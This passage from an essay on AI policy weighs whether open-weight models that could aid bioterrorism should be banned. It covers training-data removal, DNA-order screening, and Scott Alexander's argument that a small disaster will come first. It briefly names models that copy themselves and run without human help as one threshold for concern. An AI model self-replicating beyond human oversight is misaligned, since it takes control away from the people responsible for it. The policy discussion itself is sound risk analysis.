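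Other measures could reduce the deaths directly. The author guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds, though someone could train the knowledge back in. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. The author would oppose open weights for models that speed up AI research by about half, or that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. The post dates from 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was new, so its conclusion may not apply to current models, which may have passed those limits.

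### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar position for different reasons. He thinks publishing dangerous models probably can't last, but he would not put effort into banning them in advance. He points out that most bioterrorists fail, and that the median number of deaths in the attacks he looked up is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small disaster to come first and governments to act quickly afterward.

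Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the two stages. If amateurs with AI help attempt an attack once every two years on average, and the dangerous stage comes one year after the mild one, there is a 61% chance that no warning arrives in time. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would lower that chance. He also thinks hacking alone will alarm governments first.

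His argument has a further problem, stated in premise 1 of the argument for restriction. A ban passed in a panic would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in use. That may be tolerable if the model that alarmed the government was only mildly dangerous. But if several stronger models were already public by then, the ban would come too late to contain them, and even casual attackers, who don't look for substitutes when a model is restricted, could keep using them.
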